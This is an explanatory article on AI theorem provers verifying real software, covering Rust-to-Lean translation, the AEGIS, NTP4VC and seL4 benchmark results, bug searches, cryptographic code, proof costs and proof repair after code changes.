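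Every translated function has three possible outcomes, which Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, list as `ok` with a result, `fail` for a crash, and `div` for a program that never stops. Arithmetic that might overflow, division, and access to an element of a list can all fail. Here is a Rust loop that doubles a number n − 1 times:

```rust
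while k < n - 1 {
    factor = factor * 2;
    k += 1;
}
```

In Lean, with names and types simplified, one pass through the loop becomes a function:

```lean
def doublingStep (n : Usize) (factor : I64) (k : Usize) := do
  let last ← n - 1
  if k < last then
    let newFactor ← factor * 2
    let newK ← k + 1
    ok (cont (newFactor, newK))
  else
    ok (done factor)
```

Each `←` runs an operation, and the code continues only if that operation succeeds. `cont` passes the new values to the next iteration, and `done` returns the final result. A second function repeats this step until the step returns `done`.

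The loop comes from a program in AEGIS, the set of verification tasks that Ganguly and colleagues generated from Rust code. The program computes the sum of the exclusive ors (XORs) of all subsets of a list. XOR compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. For [1, 3], the four subsets give 0, 1, 3 and 2, which add up to 6. As a shortcut, the program combines all n numbers in the list with a bitwise "or" and multiplies the result by 2^(n−1). Here the "or" is 3, so the program returns 3 × 2 = 6.

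With integers of unlimited size, the shortcut works for any non-empty list of positive numbers. The Rust version fails on a list of 64 numbers, because the last doubling would give 2^63 and the largest signed 64-bit number is 2^63 − 1. The theorem therefore assumes at most 12 numbers, each between 1 and 20. Under these conditions the "or" stays below 32, the power of two is at most 2,048, and the product is at most 63,488. The accepted proof has to establish each of these bounds as well as the mathematical identity, and it takes 412 lines for 19 lines of Rust.

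### Trusting the translation

Lean's kernel checks a theorem about the translated program. Applying that theorem to the Rust program also requires trusting Charon, Aeneas, and the compiler that produces the machine code. Memory safety depends on Rust's own checks. This approach does not cover blocks marked `unsafe`, where programmers can switch off some of those checks.

Ganguly and colleagues guard against translation errors by running the Rust and Lean versions on the same inputs. An AI agent wrote Rust solutions to 2,356 LeetCode problems. The researchers kept a Rust program only if it passed its reference tests, both tools could translate it, and the Lean version gave the same outputs. That left 2,045 programs, or 86.8%. The other 311 could have failed at any stage, including the reference tests, so the 86.8% figure does not give an error rate for Aeneas.

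Such a comparison would expose, for instance, a translation that rounded negative numbers the wrong way, but only if a test divided a negative number. Ganguly and colleagues restricted the size of the integers and lists to let Lean evaluate them in reasonable time, so the tests may reveal little about behaviour near the 64-bit limits. If the translation had an error, a Lean theorem would still be true, but it would describe a different program.

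Hax, an alternative to Aeneas, requires more caution. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis which found that Hax's translations of some Rust code differed in meaning from the original. They used Hax only for simple functions where they considered it reliable.

### What EasyProver could and could not prove

AEGIS is much harder for EasyProver than the older benchmarks it nearly solved. A separate agent wrote 11,533 candidate specifications for the validated programs, and Ganguly and colleagues sampled 2,000 of them. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each and proved 1,054, or 52.7%. The rate was 66.7% for easy LeetCode problems and 37.6% for hard ones. It also varied by type of specification, from 84.1% for edge cases to 31.0% for explicit contracts.

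EasyProver attempted 1,997 of the statements. It proved 52.7% of them, refuted none, and left 943 unresolved. The researchers had already removed statements that random testing refuted and statements that the agent had written to be false. Some of the 943 may still be false, in which case the prover's success rate on true statements is higher than 52.7%. No other prover has a published result on the sample.

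The programs are still small and fairly tidy. Each problem asks for a single function without lasting state, and the pipeline excludes hash tables, closures and some uses of references. But the translated code already makes proofs long. The accepted proofs have a median of 104 lines, including comments and auxiliary lemmas, and Ganguly and colleagues describe seven of the larger cases in detail:

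| Program | What the theorem claims | Lines of Rust | Lines of translated Lean | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct values on diagonals | Shifting all values equally does not change the result | 55 | 253 | 1,167 |
| Triangular sum | Reversing the list does not change the result | 22 | 124 | 431 |
| XOR of subsets | The result is correct | 19 | 83 | 412 |
| Matrix reshape | The result is correct | 50 | 387 | 366 |
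| Even/odd sort | The program succeeds and preserves the length | 67 | 281 | 336 |
| Relative sort | The program succeeds | 59 | 293 | 289 |
| Merge sort | The program succeeds | 66 | 328 | unresolved |

The two longest proofs compare separate runs of a program, so they have to keep track of both. The final theorem and its proof take up only the last 38 lines of one and the last 25 of the other. Nearly everything before that connects the translated code to a simpler mathematical description.

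### Proving that a sort returns the right number of elements

The even/odd program sorts the values at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. Counting positions from 0, [4, 1, 2, 3] has 4 and 2 at even positions and 1 and 3 at odd ones, so the result is [2, 3, 4, 1]. The program splits the input into two lists, sorts each, and then takes elements from them in turn.

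The theorem guarantees only that the program returns successfully and that the output is as long as the input, not that the output is in order. The proof still has to cover the sorting, because the program produces no output if any earlier step fails.

EasyProver's proof works upwards from the innermost loops:

1. After the splitting loop has read i elements, the two lists have (i + 1)/2 and i/2 elements, rounded down. After five elements, for example, they have 3 and 2.
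2. One pass of either inner sorting loop keeps every index within the list and leaves the length unchanged. Swapping two elements takes two assignments in Rust. In Lean each assignment returns a rebuilt list, and the proof has to show that the rebuilt list has the same length.
3. The outer sorting loops therefore preserve the lengths as well.
4. In the final loop, the number of elements already taken from each list follows the same formulas as in step 1. Before the program fills position 2, it has taken one element from each list. Position 2 exists only if the input has at least three elements, so the first list has at least two, and the next read is safe.
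5. The final loop adds exactly one element for each position, so the output has the right length.

The informal argument is that sorting does not change a list's length and the program puts back everything it took out. The formal proof takes 336 lines because the translated program has six loops, each with its own variables, and every list access and addition could in principle fail.

### A merge sort that stayed unresolved

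The merge-sort theorem also states only that the program succeeds on lists of 1 to 50,000 elements. The program merges sorted runs of length 1, then 2, then 4, and so on. It has eight loops, and EasyProver did not prove the theorem within 30 minutes.

One obligation is to show that the program can compute the end of a run without overflow. The program calculates `left + 2 * width` and replaces the result with the list's length n if it is too large. With five elements, a run that starts at position 4 and has width 2 gives 8, which the program then reduces to 5. Because the machine computes the 8 first, the proof must bound the sum before it is reduced. Both `left` and `width` are below n at this point, so the sum is below 3n, or 150,000 for the longest permitted list, and fits easily.

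A prover has to derive such bounds for every calculation, show that the positions in the two runs and the output stay consistent, and pass these facts from one loop to the next. The theorem is almost certainly true, and each part looks manageable. Ganguly and colleagues did not report whether more time would have been enough. A full correctness theorem would also have to show that the output is sorted and contains the same elements as the input.

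### Searching existing code for bugs

Mistral AI used the same translation to look for errors in published Rust code. Its model Leanstral 1.5 read the translated code, inferred what the programmer probably intended, and wrote correctness properties. It then made four attempts to prove each property and, if all four failed, four attempts to prove its negation.

Across 57 repositories, the search flagged 47 violated properties. Eleven of these pointed to genuine bugs, including the varinteger overflow, and five of those bugs had not been reported on GitHub before.

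Of the 47 flagged properties, 36 did not lead to a genuine bug. Mistral AI does not explain why, but a likely reason is that the model inferred properties the programmer never intended, for instance by leaving out a condition on the input. It also does not report how many properties the model proved or could not settle, so the result does not show how much of the code was sound.

Mistral AI writes that testing and fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, would typically miss the varinteger bug. Purely random inputs would miss it, since only one of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 possible 64-bit numbers triggers it. But a careful tester would find it by trying the largest possible value, which many testing tools do automatically. A proof attempt has the advantage that nobody has to guess in advance which input matters.

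Leanstral 1.5 also proved bounds on running time, which ordinary specifications leave out. It worked on a real implementation of AVL trees, which are search trees that rebalance themselves to stay shallow. The model proved that insertion and deletion take a number of steps at most proportional to the logarithm of the tree's size. Insertion takes at most 48 steps per level of height, plus a constant. The translated program outputs a count of its own steps, so a theorem can describe its running time. The proof used over 2.7 million tokens, and the model had to condense its working notes 22 times.

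### Proofs about cryptographic code

Klaus and colleagues at the company Runtime Verification applied the translation to code behind *zero-knowledge virtual machines*, which run a program and produce a short proof that it ran correctly. Others can check the proof without rerunning the program. An error in the underlying arithmetic could invalidate every such proof, so the Ethereum Foundation paid for the verification work.

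One target was a folding step from Plonky3, a Rust toolkit for these systems. Any polynomial f can be split into its even and odd powers, f(x) = e(x²) + x · o(x²). The folding step combines the two parts into a polynomial of about half the size, e + β · o, where β is a given number. It can calculate a value of the new polynomial from two values of the old one:

e(x²) + β · o(x²) = ( f(x) + f(−x) + β · (f(x) − f(−x)) / x ) / 2.

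Adding f(x) and f(−x) cancels the odd powers, and subtracting them cancels the even ones. The arithmetic is modulo a prime p. In the translated program, the formula becomes 13 checked operations on 64-bit numbers. The theorem assumes that all inputs are below p and that p² is at most 2^64 − 1, so a product of two inputs cannot overflow. Klaus and colleagues proved that no operation fails and that the result equals the fold defined in ArkLib, a Lean library of cryptographic definitions.

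The theorem applies to a rewritten version of the code. Aeneas could not translate Plonky3's original function, `fold_matrix`, which is written for many number types. The engineers therefore wrote a simpler Rust function for 64-bit numbers and verified that. They describe it as equivalent to the original but do not report a proof. The theorem would still hold if there were a bug in the parts they left out or a mistake in the rewriting.

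The AI provers had a modest role. The engineers stated six theorems about Hax's translation of another Plonky3 function, which sets how much each round of folding shrinks the problem. Aleph proved two in February 2026, and the other four still had `sorry` as their proof in May. (The "0 sorry" in Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* refers to a separate version made with Aeneas.) One of the theorems Aleph proved states that the function's result never exceeds a given maximum, which follows from the last line of the function, where it takes the smaller of two numbers.

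In this project, the provers handled case distinctions, simple inequalities and routine simplification, while people still had to find the loop invariants and choose the algebraic lemmas. The evidence is limited to two theorems and some informal trials. By October, a stronger system, EasyProver, was finding loop invariants by itself, including those for the six loops of the even/odd sort.

### Conditions from operating systems

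NTP4VC was a difficult test of proofs about existing software until EasyProver proved nearly all of it. Xu, Luan and colleagues selected its 600 conditions from more than 7,500 (*Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, 2026). Half come from small programs chosen for their difficult algorithms and data structures, and half from 17,413 lines of C code in real projects. The second half includes 85 conditions from library functions in the Linux kernel, 24 from its scheduler, 99 from the Contiki operating system, and 16 from the mathematical library of a drone autopilot.

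Human engineers had already verified these projects, with annotations that made the conditions easy for automatic solvers. Xu and colleagues deleted three kinds of annotation that hierarchical search is meant to find automatically: intermediate claims, lemmas, and instructions to apply a lemma. On a collection of example programs, the deletion lowered the success rate of the strongest automatic method from about 99% to 62%. The same method proves only 22% of the final selection.

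About 800 handwritten rules then translate the conditions into Lean, with similar sets for Isabelle and Rocq. Xu and colleagues consider the conditions provable because the original projects had passed verification and the deleted annotations were only aids. Yet EasyProver refuted nine of the conditions. Neither group explains whether the translation or another part of the process changed their meaning, so even careful, rule-based translation is worth checking.

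Proving these conditions is also only part of verifying a program. People wrote the specifications and loop invariants. The benchmark samples a few conditions from each project, but a program is verified only when all its conditions hold.

### Proving theorems from the seL4 kernel

The seL4 operating-system kernel has about 10,000 lines of C. Verifying it completely took about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof in Isabelle, according to He, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*.

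A proof of this size depends on theorems about individual functions. One seL4 function swaps two capabilities, which are tokens that give a program access to something. A theorem states that if the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers before the swap, it contains none afterwards. The three-step human proof expands the definition of the swap into two calls to a function that stores a capability. It then applies an existing lemma that storing a valid capability creates no dangling pointers, without expanding the definition of the storing function.

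He and colleagues built a prover for such theorems that searches one step at a time. They trained small models on 181,887 examples, each pairing a proof state with the step a human took next. The search program tries to repair steps that Isabelle rejects, and it discards states for which it finds a counterexample. When the search runs out of budget, it passes the most promising states to Sledgehammer, Isabelle's counterpart of CoqHammer.

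With a 7-billion-parameter model, the system proved 77.6% of the test theorems that were still valid, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. But many seL4 theorems have very short proofs. The theorems the system solved account for only 36.2% of the lines of human proof, and it solved around 20% of the theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines.

He and colleagues also estimate that the system would save 79.8% of the effort of writing proofs. They measured how much of the beginning of each human proof the system needed before it could finish the rest. Most of this figure is the success rate, because the 77.6% of theorems that need no help each count as a complete saving. The estimate counts a one-line proof the same as a fifty-line proof, so 36.2% is a better guide to the work saved. Neither figure includes the work of writing the specifications, invariants and lemma statements,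 which people had already done.

The failures resemble those of GPT-5.2 on the graph lemma. In failed validation proofs, 61.1% of the errors in steps that Isabelle rejected came from references to lemmas, methods or constants that do not exist. The system's models are small, and Aria's complete set of proofs for Iris suggests that larger ones can do much better.

### Reusing lemmas across a codebase

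In larger projects, a prover can gain more from existing lemmas, but they are harder to find. Two of the 23 projects in VeriSoftBench average about 2.9 million tokens, too much for most models to read at once. Xin and colleagues tested models with as much of the project as would fit, and again with only the relevant definitions and lemmas. The narrower selection raised the success rate of Gemini-3-Pro, the best model tested on the full benchmark, from 34.8% to 41.0%, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 23.2% to 31.2%. The researchers made this selection using the human proofs, which don't exist for a new theorem.

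A prover can also succeed without reusing dedicated lemmas. In seL4, the human proof of a theorem about memory faults is a single compound step that relies on five existing lemmas. The system built by He and colleagues used none of the dedicated lemmas and wrote a 29-step proof instead.

EasyProver's proof about the XOR program contains two lemmas stating the same fact, that the "or" of two small 64-bit numbers agrees with the "or" of the corresponding natural numbers. Separate child agents probably wrote them, since a child starts without knowing what the others have proved. The kernel accepts duplicates, and they do no harm in a benchmark, but in a project that people maintain for years, each copy may need fixing after a change.

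### The price of a proof

Proof search now costs little compared with the people involved. Claude Opus 5.5's proofs of the VeriContest theorems cost about $1.35 each on average. When He and colleagues ran their tree search with commercial models instead of their own, it cost about $4.10 per theorem. The two sets of theorems differ too much for a direct comparison.

Runtime Verification, by contrast, describes a typical first project as four to eight weeks of work for two engineers, usually on one function or a small module. The engineers isolate the code, translate it, agree on a specification with the client and prove the theorems, which is the only step that better provers shorten.

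Incompatible Lean versions add to the work. Aeneas, Hax and the cryptographic libraries each required a different version, so at first the engineers could not use them in one project. The maintainers had to coordinate their updates, and even afterwards the Hax and Aeneas work used different versions.

### When the code changes

Software usually changes after it is verified. Runtime Verification's projects recheck the proofs after every code change, which immediately reveals any that no longer work.

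Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often this happens when the program's behaviour stays the same. They made 458 edited versions of VERINA programs, and Lean confirmed that each always gives the same output as the original. They checked the old proofs, unchanged, against the new programs. The table shows how many proofs still worked, both for the human-written proofs that come with VERINA and for proofs by three specialised models.

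| Change to the program | Human-written proofs | Models' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Store the result in a variable, then return it | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole program into a helper function | 2.2% | 10.0–25.0% |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18.2% | 20.0–25.0% |
| Swap two operands, such as a + b | 18.2% | 54.5–60.6% |
| Reverse an if-then-else | 66.7% | 87.5–100% |

A program that returns the last digit of a number shows why helper functions cause so much trouble. In simplified form, the edit looks like this:

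```lean
-- before
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10

-- after
def digitHelper (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := digitHelper n
```

A proof that begins with `simp [lastDigit]` replaces the program's name with its definition. Before the edit, this exposes `n % 10`. After the edit moves that expression into `digitHelper`, it exposes only the helper's name, and the rest of the proof no longer works. Changing the first step to `simp [lastDigit, digitHelper]` fixes the proof.

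Many of the breaks are as easy to repair. Mandiga and Li tried single-name edits on 139 suitable failures and repaired 109 (78%). On the same tasks, the models' proofs also held up better than the human ones, by 16 to 20 percentage points. But those comparisons cover only 21 to 25 short programs, and the human proofs were written to show that the tasks were solvable, not to last.

Changing a program's behaviour can require a new proof argument. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes a repair of this kind to a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. The collector, written in C with proofs in Rocq, sorts objects into generations by age and often cleans up only a young generation. The original version assumed that the program using it never changed an object after creating it. This meant that an old object could never point to a younger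 one, and the proof relied on that property.

The new version allows existing objects to change. Suppose an old object x receives a pointer to a young object y, and nothing else points to y. A collector that cleans up the young generation without checking x would treat y as unused, leaving x with an invalid pointer. The new collector keeps a list of all such pointers and checks it first. The old assumption is now false, so repairing individual proof steps would not have been enough.

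OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed instead the condition that every pointer from an older object to a younger one is on the list. Wang judged this to be the right condition, and Codex updated the proofs to use it. The repair took 12 days, with 59.3 hours of active work by Codex, 415 prompts from Wang and 13,305 tool calls. It also built on more than a year of human preparation.

Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April 2026. Two days later, a review of its assumptions showed that the specification of the C code still required that no old object point to a younger one. The proofs were valid, but the guarantee for the C program excluded the situation that the new version was meant to handle. Wang and Codex replaced the condition with the new one throughout the specification. Wang sent 81 of the 415 prompts in the last three days, after Rocq had accepted the main theorem.
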